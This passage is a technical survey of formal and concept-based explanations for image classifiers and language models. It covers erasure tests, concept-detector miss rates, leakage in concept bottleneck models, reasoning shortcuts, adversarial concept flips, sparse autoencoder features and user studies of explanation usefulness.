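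This result of Canizales and colleagues concerns the definition and does not cover a shortcut in their search. Two of their algorithms shrink a contrastive set by trying to remove each concept once instead of checking every subset. Without monotonicity, a single pass may leave the final set too large, as it can for probabilistic explanations. Erasing the concepts in that set still changes the label, because the program has tested exactly that erasure.

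These sets could also expose false sufficient explanations. In the ship example, erasing "sea" alone changes the label, so {sea} is a contrastive explanation. The single check accepts {harbour} as sufficient, but {harbour} shares no concept with {sea}, so by the hitting-set duality it cannot be. A program that has found both kinds of explanation for an image could make this comparison without calling the network again.

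### What the experiments found

Canizales and colleagues explained CLIP itself and four other classifiers, a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each of two datasets. RIVAL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects, and EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land. They built the vocabularies from about 13,000 common words in image captions. After removing near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, they kept the 150 to 300 words with the highest average strength, positive or negative, for each network. They explained groups of up to 700 images that shared both a true class and a predicted class.

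They kept only the images for which the full set of concepts counted as an explanation under every erasure method in use. This excludes images whose label changed even with every concept kept, which can happen because SPLiCE rebuilds the representation. It happened so often with VGG19 that they dropped SPLiCE for that network. The rule also excludes images whose label stayed the same after the entire vocabulary was erased, since they have no contrastive explanation. For CLIP on RIVAL-10, erasing all 150 words changed the label for at least 75% of images with each method. The results below therefore cover only images that could be explained with the vocabulary. For the excluded images, either the network relied on something else or the editing failed.

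A single image can have thousands of explanations. With Ortho, a search based on the hitting-set duality found an average of 43 sufficient sets and 8 contrastive sets per image for correctly classified cars. Another algorithm then tested each explanation found for one car on all the others, which raised the averages to 548 and 1,602. For lakes that VGG19 labelled as pasture, the same procedure reached 10,234 sufficient sets per image.

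A few explanations recur across many images. In each of the four groups in the main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to cover every image, meaning each image had at least one of them. Explanations of one or two words usually covered more images than longer ones. When the researchers split a group in half at random, the most common explanations were mostly the same in both halves. The method is therefore more useful for describing a group than for explaining a single photograph, which has hundreds of other equally valid explanations. For the sufficient sets, though, coverage depends on the single check and its assumption.

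The erasure method greatly affects the result. The table shows explanations for the same ResNet18 and the same class, correctly classified cars:

| Method | Sufficient sets per image | Most common one | Contrastive sets per image | Most common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | 548 | flight(−), in 88% of images | 1,602 | drive, flight(−), animal(−), wild(−), hunter(−), farm(−), in 19% |
| SPLiCE | 92 | wagon, continental, golf, civic, in 17% | 56 | civic, in 47% |
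| LEACE | none found in time | – | 167 | wheel, barrier(−), in 89% |

With Ortho, the most common reason for the label "car" is that the image does not suggest flight, which makes some sense because the network's other classes include planes and birds. "Golf" and "civic" probably appear because they are also car models. Ortho gives six words and LEACE two, possibly because the methods treat related concepts differently. Ortho preserves the scores of all the words it does not erase, so it has to erase several words before the label changes. LEACE removes everything in the representation that varies linearly with a word, which may also remove much of the information about related words. No erasure method consistently gave the best coverage, and the experiments provide no independent way to decide which of the three descriptions of the network is right.

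### "Fairy" and "coal"

When CLIP correctly classifies satellite images as annual crops, {fairy} and {coal} are among the five most common explanations. For the same class, VGG19's most common explanations include {modest}, {memorial} and {jacket}, each appearing in at least 88% of images. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant words as a sign that a network relies on spurious features, but the explanation method could also have produced them.

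Canizales and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro judge which words were relevant to each class, and VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible explanations. They suggest that the linear maps may be responsible. Translation into CLIP's space is a likely cause for VGG19, which loses the most in the round trip. It cannot easily explain "fairy", because the network there is CLIP, whose representations are already in the right space. Some loss in translation remains possible, however, since "horns" fell from 0.76 to 0.51 in the round trip they report for CLIP.

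The error is more likely to be in the name. The experiment shows that CLIP's decision depends on a direction, but only the text encoder links that direction to the word "fairy". The vocabulary comes from captions of everyday photographs, and the researchers had removed the words closest to the class names. If CLIP recognises cropland by a direction close to "crop", the effect must be attributed to remaining words whose directions partly overlap with it. A useful control would be to erase random directions of equal strength. If this changed the label as often as erasing "fairy" does, the word would not help explain why CLIP chose the label.

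*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of linear map but builds a separate vocabulary for each image. A language model and a vision-language model propose descriptions that are likely to be relevant, and the method ranks them by their similarity to the features behind the decision. This probably excludes implausible descriptions, such as "fairy" for an image of a field. However, a network that made its decision for a strange reason would also get a sensible-looking explanation.

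Canizales and colleagues also tested whether the concept names match what is in the images. For contrastive explanations such as {sea, freight} for ships, they used an image generator to remove the named things from the photographs, for instance by replacing the sea with grass. Erasing the two concepts from the representation changes the label, but 96% of the edited photographs kept their label, and the concepts still had positive strengths in the new representations. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers "sea" from context, such as the presence of a ship. An equally possible explanation is that the direction never stood specifically for visible sea. In both cases, {sea, freight} describes how the head responds to an edited representation, and a reader who used it to predict the labels of ships without sea would usually be wrong.

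### Testing whether a concept matters

Statistical tests avoid erasure altogether. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a network's score for a class depends on a concept, with a limit on the rate of false positives. They distinguish three versions of the claim:

- Across all images, the score varies with the concept's strength.
- Across all images, it still does so once the other concepts are known. The score for "dog" might vary with "stick", but not once "tail" and "paws" are known.
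- For one image, adding the concept to a set of known concepts changes the range of scores to expect.

Each test is a bet against the claim that the concept does not matter. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that if a bettor makes a large profit at odds that would be fair under a hypothesis, the profit is evidence against that hypothesis. In the second version of the test, each round compares an image's real combination of score and concept strengths with a copy that replaces the tested concept's strength with a random value typical given the other concepts. The bettor wins if the real combination fits the pattern of earlier rounds better than the copy does. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes part of the total each round. If the stake is half the total and a win pays 60% of the stake, each win multiplies the total by 1.3,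 and twelve in a row bring it to 23. If the concept does not matter, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so a total of 20 justifies concluding that it does. Concepts rank as more important when the total reaches 20 sooner.

Testing many concepts produces more false positives, so the threshold rises. With 20 concepts, the first concept has to reach 400, the second 200 and the third 133, which keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%. The guarantee for the second and third versions of the test also assumes that the random values come from the correct distribution. Teneggi and Sulam estimate that distribution from data, which is practical for about 20 concepts but would be hard for thousands of pixels.

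In an experiment with a known answer, a network counted coloured digits in images where the number of green fives affected the number of red threes only if orange threes were present. The single-image test detected this condition, whereas a standard heatmap highlighted only the red threes. On photographs of animals, the tests ranked concepts more consistently across eight vision-language models than a simpler linear method did. They also agreed better with a list of each animal's attributes, scoring 0.65 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the linear method. Agreement with the list is weaker evidence, because a network may rely on the absence of stripes or ignore a visible tail.

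Erasure and these tests can disagree about the same concept. Suppose a head uses only "wheel", and "road" has a separate direction but appears in nearly every image with wheels. Erasing "road" changes nothing, but the first test finds that the score depends on it. The second test corrects this only if "wheel" is on the concept list. A positive result is also weaker than a sufficient explanation, since it shows that the score depends on a concept without showing that any set of concepts fixes the label. The single-image test could be adapted to get closer to a sufficient explanation. It already draws representations that match an image on chosen concepts, so counting how many keep the label would estimate a probabilistic explanation.

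*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) starts from neurons instead of a list of words. Its method, CUTTIE, groups a layer's neurons into a tree of clusters and tests whether a cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests the whole layer first, then smaller clusters only inside those that pass. The significance threshold shrinks in proportion to cluster size. In a layer of 100 neurons, a cluster of ten has to pass at 0.5% and a single neuron at 0.05% if the chance of even one false finding in the tree is to stay within 5%. Testing clusters helps because two neurons with nearly the same activity each look redundant when the other is known, even though the pair may be essential.

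In CUTTIE, the researchers name neurons only after selecting them. They looked at what the selected neurons respond to in a network that predicts the activity of DNA in different cell types, and matched it to known regulatory patterns in DNA. They also point out that when the data are continuous, no test of this kind can both control false positives in every possible case and detect real effects. Such a test therefore needs an assumption that narrows the cases, and CUTTIE assumes that the regressions predicting each cluster from the other neurons are accurate enough.

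## What the name of a learned concept guarantees

An explanation such as {wings} can support two claims. The first is that the network returns "bird" whenever the concept detector detects wings. A verifier can prove this from the head alone if the head receives only the detectors' outputs. The second, which most readers will take the explanation to mean, is that the network returns "bird" whenever a picture contains wings. This also requires the detector to detect wings whenever they are present, which no proof about the head can show.

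Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs contain wings:

| | Detector reports wings | Detector does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wings in the photograph | 190 | 10 |
| No wings | 40 | 760 |

The proof covers the 230 photographs in the left column. These include 190 of the 200 that contain wings, so the second claim holds for at least 95% of photographs with wings. The other ten may or may not get the label "bird". False alarms do not weaken the second claim, but they mislead readers, because 40 of the 230 photographs the detector flags as having wings (17%) contain none.

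In general,

P(label is c among inputs with the property) ≥ 1 − the detector's miss rate.

If an explanation names three concepts and each detector misses 5% of the pictures that have all three properties, the guarantee could cover as few as 85% of those pictures, because the detectors may miss different ones. A miss rate is an average, like a surrogate's rate of disagreement, so it does not show which pictures the detector misses.

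A detector with high published accuracy can still have a high miss rate. Typical detectors for the bird dataset CUB200 are about 96% accurate on average, but a detector for a property found in 4% of pictures can reach 96% by always predicting that the property is absent.

Some misses come from the way people build detectors. They usually collect pictures with and without the property and find a flat boundary between the network's internal representations of the two groups. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that such a boundary may not exist, even in a network that classifies perfectly. For example, a network might represent each picture as two numbers, with tigers near (0,0), zebras near (1,1), lions near (1,0) and cows near (0,1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the two striped animals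 from the two plain ones, so a linear detector for stripes must be wrong about at least one animal. The paper instead lets a concept occupy a curved or scattered region, which described the concepts in its tests more accurately. The drawback for formal explanations is that a curved boundary is harder for a verifier to handle.

One way to include detector errors in a guarantee is to measure them on fresh data. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound perception errors statistically, and combines this with a symbolic proof that assumes the errors stay within the bound. If someone measures the error in 99 cases, the error in a new case from the same source has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of those measured. The bounds vary with the system's state, because a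 single bound would be needlessly wide where errors are small. For wings, one could measure the miss rate separately for close and distant birds. The combined guarantee is statistical and does not hold against an attacker who looks for pictures the detector misses.

### Extra information in concept scores

A concept bottleneck model is a network designed to be explained in terms of concepts. Its encoder predicts each concept on a list chosen in advance, and its head predicts the label from those predictions. Koh and colleagues popularised the design in 2020. The encoder usually outputs a score for each concept, and that score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests.

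For example, suppose a head returns "sparrow" when the score for "wings" is at least 0.9 and "finch" when it is between 0.5 and 0.9. During training, the encoder learns to output 0.95 for sparrows and 0.7 for finches. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as detecting wings, the detection is correct for every bird, but the score also encodes the species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps a model predict "male".

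Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, known as leakage, in 2021. That same year, Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for a single concept did not show where that concept was in the image. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues related leakage to concept lists that do not fully determine the label, and proposed models whose heads read only yes/no values.

Leakage can make an explanation's wording misleading even when the proof about the head is valid. In the bird example, the statement "the score for wings is 0.95" is sufficient for "sparrow", but a reader who sees only the word "wings" would wrongly conclude that wings guarantee a sparrow. The word "wings" corresponds to the statement "the score is at least 0.5", which a verifier would reject because a score of 0.7 gives "finch". Formal explanations can therefore guard against this kind of leakage if they state only whether each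 score is above or below its threshold, and let the score take any value on that side. With heavy leakage, even the full list of such statements may fail to guarantee the label.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid leakage. Training rewards the model when a concept's score contains everything about that concept, but does not penalise it when the score contains anything else. In two of the paper's tests, on the artificial image datasets MPI3D and Shapes3D, the label was an object's shape and the concepts were other properties, such as its colour and size. Shape is hard to predict from these concepts, so a model that used only them should do badly.

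| Label accuracy | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 99.9% | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Head limited to yes/no concept values | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Almudévar and colleagues' model, strictest setting | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The bottleneck model predicted shape almost perfectly, so its scores for the other properties must also have encoded shape. Almudévar and colleagues propose a model with an added penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation around those values increases the penalty, so training discourages the model from keeping the extra information.

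Almudévar and colleagues tested the remedy by measuring how much the scores reduce uncertainty about properties missing from the concept list, beyond the reduction from the concepts themselves. On MPI3D, an ordinary bottleneck model's scores reduced uncertainty about such a property by 28%, while those of the strictest version of the new model did not reduce it at all. On CIFAR-10, the figure fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The remedy therefore worked much better on MPI3D's artificial scenes than on CIFAR-10's photographs, and they acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied data.

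### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show why accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage. They trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, giving concept accuracy ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted every concept and label correctly. They then fed each model's head the true concept values in place of the predicted scores. One model did as well as a head trained on true values from the start, while the other did 67 percentage points worse because its head depended on information that the true values do not contain.

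This test can expose leakage but can't rule it out, so Parisini and colleagues also measure the information directly. For each concept, they compute

leakage = (I(score, label) − I(true value, label)) / H(label),

and count negative results as zero. H(label) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the part of it that the score or the true value removes. Suppose there are four equally common species, so that the uncertainty is 2 bits, and two of the species have crests. The true value of "crest" halves the possibilities and so removes 1 bit. If the score takes a different value for each species, it removes both bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second measure does the same for pairs of concepts, since a score for "crest" may also carry information about "beak".

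Across eight test settings, the correlation between the first measure and the accuracy lost when the head received true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Putting more weight on concept accuracy during training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues eliminated it by design when they trained the encoder and head separately and passed only yes/no values between them.

These measurements are estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a related measure and find that its stability depends on the auxiliary classifier used to compute it. A low result can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' first measure to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098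 and 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a proof about its concepts alone would not cover the network, however little they leak.

On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that the same kind of energy-based model kept more information about unlisted properties than an ordinary bottleneck model. It removed 47% of the uncertainty about those properties, compared with 18% for the bottleneck model. One should therefore check what the head receives before relying on a leakage score.

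### Symbols with the wrong meanings

Leakage can occur even when a detector always identifies its concept correctly. In neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a network with explicit rules, the network can also learn the wrong symbols and still give the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and illustrates it with a system that sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums.

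Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. If the network classifies every 4 as some digit a, it must classify every 5 as 9 − a, which allows ten possibilities. If it classifies every 3 as b, it must classify every 2 as 5 − b, which allows six. This gives 60 ways to get every sum right, and only one of them classifies all four digits correctly. In another, the network classifies each 4 as a 5 and each 5 as a 4. A formal explanation stating that the symbols 5 and 4 guarantee the answer 9 would then be provably true of the system but would name the digits in the wrong order.

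*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studied how such shortcuts arise and concluded that they are difficult to prevent. The general condition, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), is that the rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts. Label accuracy then cannot show whether the concepts are correct. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds cases in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports a red light cannot break the rule "if there is a red light, brake".

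More varied training data can remove shortcuts. In the digit example, adding pairs of a 4 and a 3, labelled 7, forces a + b = 7 and leaves six possible readings. Adding pairs of 4s, labelled 8, forces a = 4 and leaves only the correct one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a constraint problem of this kind and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as two digits that can swap places without changing any required sum. This suggests using a solver before training to search for a second reading that fits all the labels.

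The check gives different results for two systems whose proofs came up earlier. Paul and colleagues' digit network learned only from final answers, such as whether one binary number is greater than another. If it swapped 0 and 1, it would read 000 and 101 as 111 and 010 and answer "yes" instead of "no", so the training labels exclude the swap. But a network that learned only from the driving rule of Manginas and colleagues could confuse a red light with a car in front without breaking the rule, because both require braking. Manginas and colleagues avoided this problem by training their object detector on frames in which people had labelled red lights and cars.

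Labelling a few concepts directly is often the simplest remedy. In the 60-reading example, labelling one 4 and one 3 would be enough if the network reads every copy of a digit the same way. Requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols is less reliable. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows a system that satisfies the rules and reconstructs its input, yet learns the wrong concepts. Reconstruction requires different digits to have different symbols, but swapped symbols are just as distinct as correct ones. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes learned prototypes as another remedy.

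### Small changes that flip a concept

Even a detector that learned the right meaning can fail when someone alters the picture slightly. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter the concepts a bottleneck model predicts but keep its label. In one example, a barely visible change to a knee X-ray greatly raises the model's score for bone spurs without changing its overall disease grade. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat the patient for bone spurs that are not there.

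The table shows how often their attack removed a targeted concept. For the X-rays, where concepts have numerical values, a change of more than 2 counted as a success.

| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Encoder first, then head | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With altered images added | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The last row is the proposed defence. At each step, it searches for a small change to a training image that causes as many concept errors as possible, then trains the model to give the correct concepts for the altered image. This makes the tested attacks less successful, but does not prove that other attacks will fail.

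Crabbé and van der Schaar got a more favourable result on MNIST, where their scores for how strongly a whole class is associated with a concept stayed stable under small changes to the images. The two results are compatible because Crabbé and van der Schaar designed the changes to alter the network's label, not its concepts, and a score for a whole class can stay stable even if individual detections change.

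A verifier can replace the search for attacks with a proof. For an image v in which the detector reports wings, the statement to prove is

for every x in X: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then the detector reports wings in x.

If this holds for every concept in a sufficient explanation, every image within ε of v also gets the same label, because all those images keep the concepts that guarantee the label. But the proof shows only that the detector is consistent. A detector that reports wings in every image would pass at any ε. Concluding that the nearby images contain wings therefore also requires that the original report be right and that the changes be too small to remove the wings.

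Paul and colleagues' pixel explanations contain proofs of this type for digits, since they show that the network keeps classifying an image as a 0 or a 1. Manginas and colleagues' robustness proofs certify only that the final answer stays the same, not that each symbol does. For example, if the network classified a 4 as a 5 and a 5 as a 4, the sum would still be 9.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, also certify labels, using a statistical method called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that wins the most votes. If the top two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under noise of size σ, the winner cannot change within a distance of

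R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues add the noise to the numbers from which an image generator produces each picture, so R measures changes to those numbers, not to pixels.

They found no general advantage for concept bottlenecks. On bird pictures, the bottleneck model resisted attacks on the generator's input better than an ordinary network, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that switched concepts in the generator. Adding concepts did not consistently help. With a list of 27 concepts, flipping the largest number tested changed the bottleneck model's label slightly less often than the ordinary network's (9.29% against 9.42%), but with 36 concepts it did so slightly more often (3.11% against 2.65%).

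The same voting method could certify a single concept detector, but the guarantee would apply to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the detector's original output. A formal explanation could use the certificate only if the network were changed so that the head received the vote instead.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

So far, people have chosen the concepts in advance. In language models, researchers often let a sparse autoencoder find them. This is a small network that rewrites an internal representation z as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary:

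z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The directions dᵢ and the offset b are the same for every input, while the strengths fᵢ depend on the input and are mostly zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts in which it is active. These directions, often called features, are attractive units for an explanation because each often seems to stand for one idea.

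Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

Earlier work had found that features split as dictionaries grow. For example, a feature for base64 text became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. The reconstruction improved if the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if it duplicated something already there. They estimated which case applied from how closely the feature's direction matched any direction in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, small dictionaries are incomplete,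 since 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

A different problem with large dictionaries is that they can learn combinations of basic properties instead of the properties themselves. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the picture equally well, but the sparsity penalty is lower with nine features.

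To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction with about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

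Absorption is a related effect. Suppose one feature represents "begins with S" and another represents the word "short". Because "short" always begins with S, its own feature can include that information, and the general feature no longer needs to be active. This saves one active feature, but the feature named "begins with S" now systematically misses "short". Someone who names the feature from the texts in which it is active will not see these misses.

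Researchers have continued to question these units. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that someone can manipulate the units with small changes to a text, and concludes that they are not yet reliable enough for monitoring language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders against random baselines and cites a 2025 finding that those trained on the same data learn different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looks for features that combine several meanings or duplicate one another. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than rejecting the method.

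### Minimal explanations when the dictionary changes

Suppose a network labels every blue shape "cold" and is given a blue square. With the six-feature dictionary, the minimal explanation is {blue}. With the nine-feature dictionary, it is {blue square}, which mentions the shape even though the decision does not depend on it. Both explanations are correct and minimal, because minimality requires only that no whole unit can be removed, as with superpixels.

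We therefore cannot conclude from {blue square} that the network uses shape. We can compare the two explanations by what they cover, but not by how many units they contain. {blue} covers every blue shape, whereas {blue square} covers only some of them. In a real dictionary, "feature i is active" is a condition on the representation z, so a verifier can check whether an explanation from one dictionary implies an explanation from another. If several retrained dictionaries give explanations that cover nearly the same representations, the finding does not depend much on the dictionary, even if every name has changed. If their coverage differs widely, a user needs to know which dictionary produced the explanation, just as a user of a pixel explanation needs to know its ε.

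A second difficulty is that the dictionary only approximates z. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's representation with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, the model kept 98% of the performance that it loses when the representation is set to zero. The difference between z and its reconstruction affects the output but belongs to no feature. A proof about the original network must let this difference vary, like the extra input in a sidechannel model. Otherwise, the proof covers only a modified network that uses the reconstruction in place of z.

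### When concepts can be recovered

Under certain assumptions, enough data can determine which concepts produced it. Such concepts are identifiable, meaning that every solution that fits the data contains the same concepts. In reasoning shortcuts, the concepts are not identifiable, because several readings of the digits fit the data equally well.

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) shows that classical methods can recover concepts that are independent of one another and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The second condition matters because two independent properties that follow bell curves with the same spread form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. We therefore can't tell from the cloud whether the true axes are "size" and "brightness" or two mixtures of them. If each property is instead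 spread evenly between two limits, the cloud is a square, and we can find the axes from the directions of its sides.

Real concepts are often dependent, as wings and beaks are. For such cases, Leemann and colleagues propose two methods that use assumptions about how concepts combine to form an image. These methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods. Leemann and colleagues emphasise that concepts can be reliably recovered without human labels only under strict conditions.

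*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) assumes that all concepts are built from basic ones whose directions are linearly independent, meaning that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. This assumption would exclude the nine-feature dictionary if each combination is the sum of a colour and a shape, because then

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square.

Each of these four directions is therefore a weighted sum of the other three. Sparse autoencoders are trained without such a restriction, so the theorem does not show that their features are the basic ones.

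*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) assumes nothing about the type of concept or the form of the model, but requires enough diversity across classes. If every class in a dataset had either both wings and a beak or neither, the data could not separate the two concepts. Adding butterflies, which have wings but no beak, and turtles, which have a beak but no wings, would help distinguish the two concepts.

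Even when these conditions hold, the result in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* recovers the basic concepts without their order, and their values only up to a linear change of scale. It can therefore show that a direction corresponds to one real property, but not that the property is "wings" or how high a value must be to count as "present". People still have to use labelled pictures to decide both, and the resulting detector has a miss rate.

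## Whether people understand larger units better

Superpixels include pixels that were not needed for the decision, and concepts depend on detectors that can miss them. Researchers accept these drawbacks because they expect people to understand larger units better than pixels. Bassan and Katz concluded this about superpixels after looking at sample images themselves. Testing the claim requires experiments with other people and a decision about what counts as understanding.

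### Prediction, spotting errors and preference

The most demanding measure of understanding is whether people can predict the label a network will give a new image, even when that label is wrong. A second measure is whether they can spot a fault in the network, such as labelling any dog on snow a wolf. The easiest measure to collect is preference, where people pick the explanation they like better or rate how clear it is.

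Preference is the weakest of these because people's answers need not depend on the network. People can say whether they prefer {harbour, sea} or a scatter of 200 pixels without knowing what the network does, and they would probably give the same answer if the words were wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that liking an explanation does not make anyone better at predicting the network. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Researchers still rely on opinions. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations and chose which of two they understood better.

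Prediction tests can mislead too. If people can see the explanation during the test and it reveals the label, they can answer correctly without understanding anything. Colin and colleagues therefore show explanations only during training. Some researchers replace the human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that these models can bypass the explanations, so their correct predictions may not depend on the explanations at all.

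### Pixel maps and learned concepts

In Colin and colleagues' experiments, participants studied five images with the network's labels, predicted its labels for seven new images, and then did the same twice more with other images. During training, some groups also saw heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the network. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios:

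- huskies and wolves, labelled by a network that relies on the background
- leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape
- kit foxes and red foxes, half of them mislabelled by the network

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure to test concepts on 465 people, with otters and beavers in place of the leaves. Its method finds a few features in the network's last layer that reproduce the label when all the others are set to zero. It turns each feature into a predicate, such as "feature 257 is at least 0.8", and looks for an image region that makes the predicate false when blurred. People see these concepts as highlighted regions without names. The study compared them with concepts from two earlier methods, ACE and *CRAFT* (2022).

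The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations. The first three rows come from Colin and colleagues and the rest from Geng and colleagues.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves, or otters and beavers | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels: Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Pixels: SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
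| Concepts: VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Concepts: ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Concepts: CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

These figures do not show an advantage for concepts. The best heatmaps helped about as much as the best concepts, and two of the three concept methods barely helped. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and participants. Without explanations, people predicted about 60% of the fox labels in the first study and 86% in the second, so the second left less room for improvement. Within Geng and colleagues' study, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT in the first two scenarios, so how a method finds and displays its concepts matters a lot.

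Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions of an image affect the network's output but not which features of those regions do. A reader who sees a highlighted ear cannot tell whether its pointed tip or its broad base mattered. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Concepts did not help with the foxes either, although they should supply the missing information. This may be because an unnamed concept shown as a highlighted region has the same limitation. Participants in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) also found concepts rather difficult to interpret. Some could not see how a highlighted region was supposed to show that the position of an animal's legs mattered. A name such as "pointed ears" might help,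 but neither Colin and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues tested named concepts.

An older experiment is less favourable to pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on an image or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. But the question was about concepts, so they had to translate the pixels into concepts to answer it.

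Colin and colleagues also found that heatmaps that scored better on a standard measure of faithfulness to the network were no more useful to people. A proof is a much stronger guarantee than such a score, but this result is a reason to doubt that a proof alone would help readers.

### How many concepts people can handle

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations built from named concepts on 125 online workers. Each explanation was a weighted list of concepts for one of four types of scene, such as a bedroom. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the scene type with the highest score counted as the prediction. A comparison group saw ten example images of each scene type instead.

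| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
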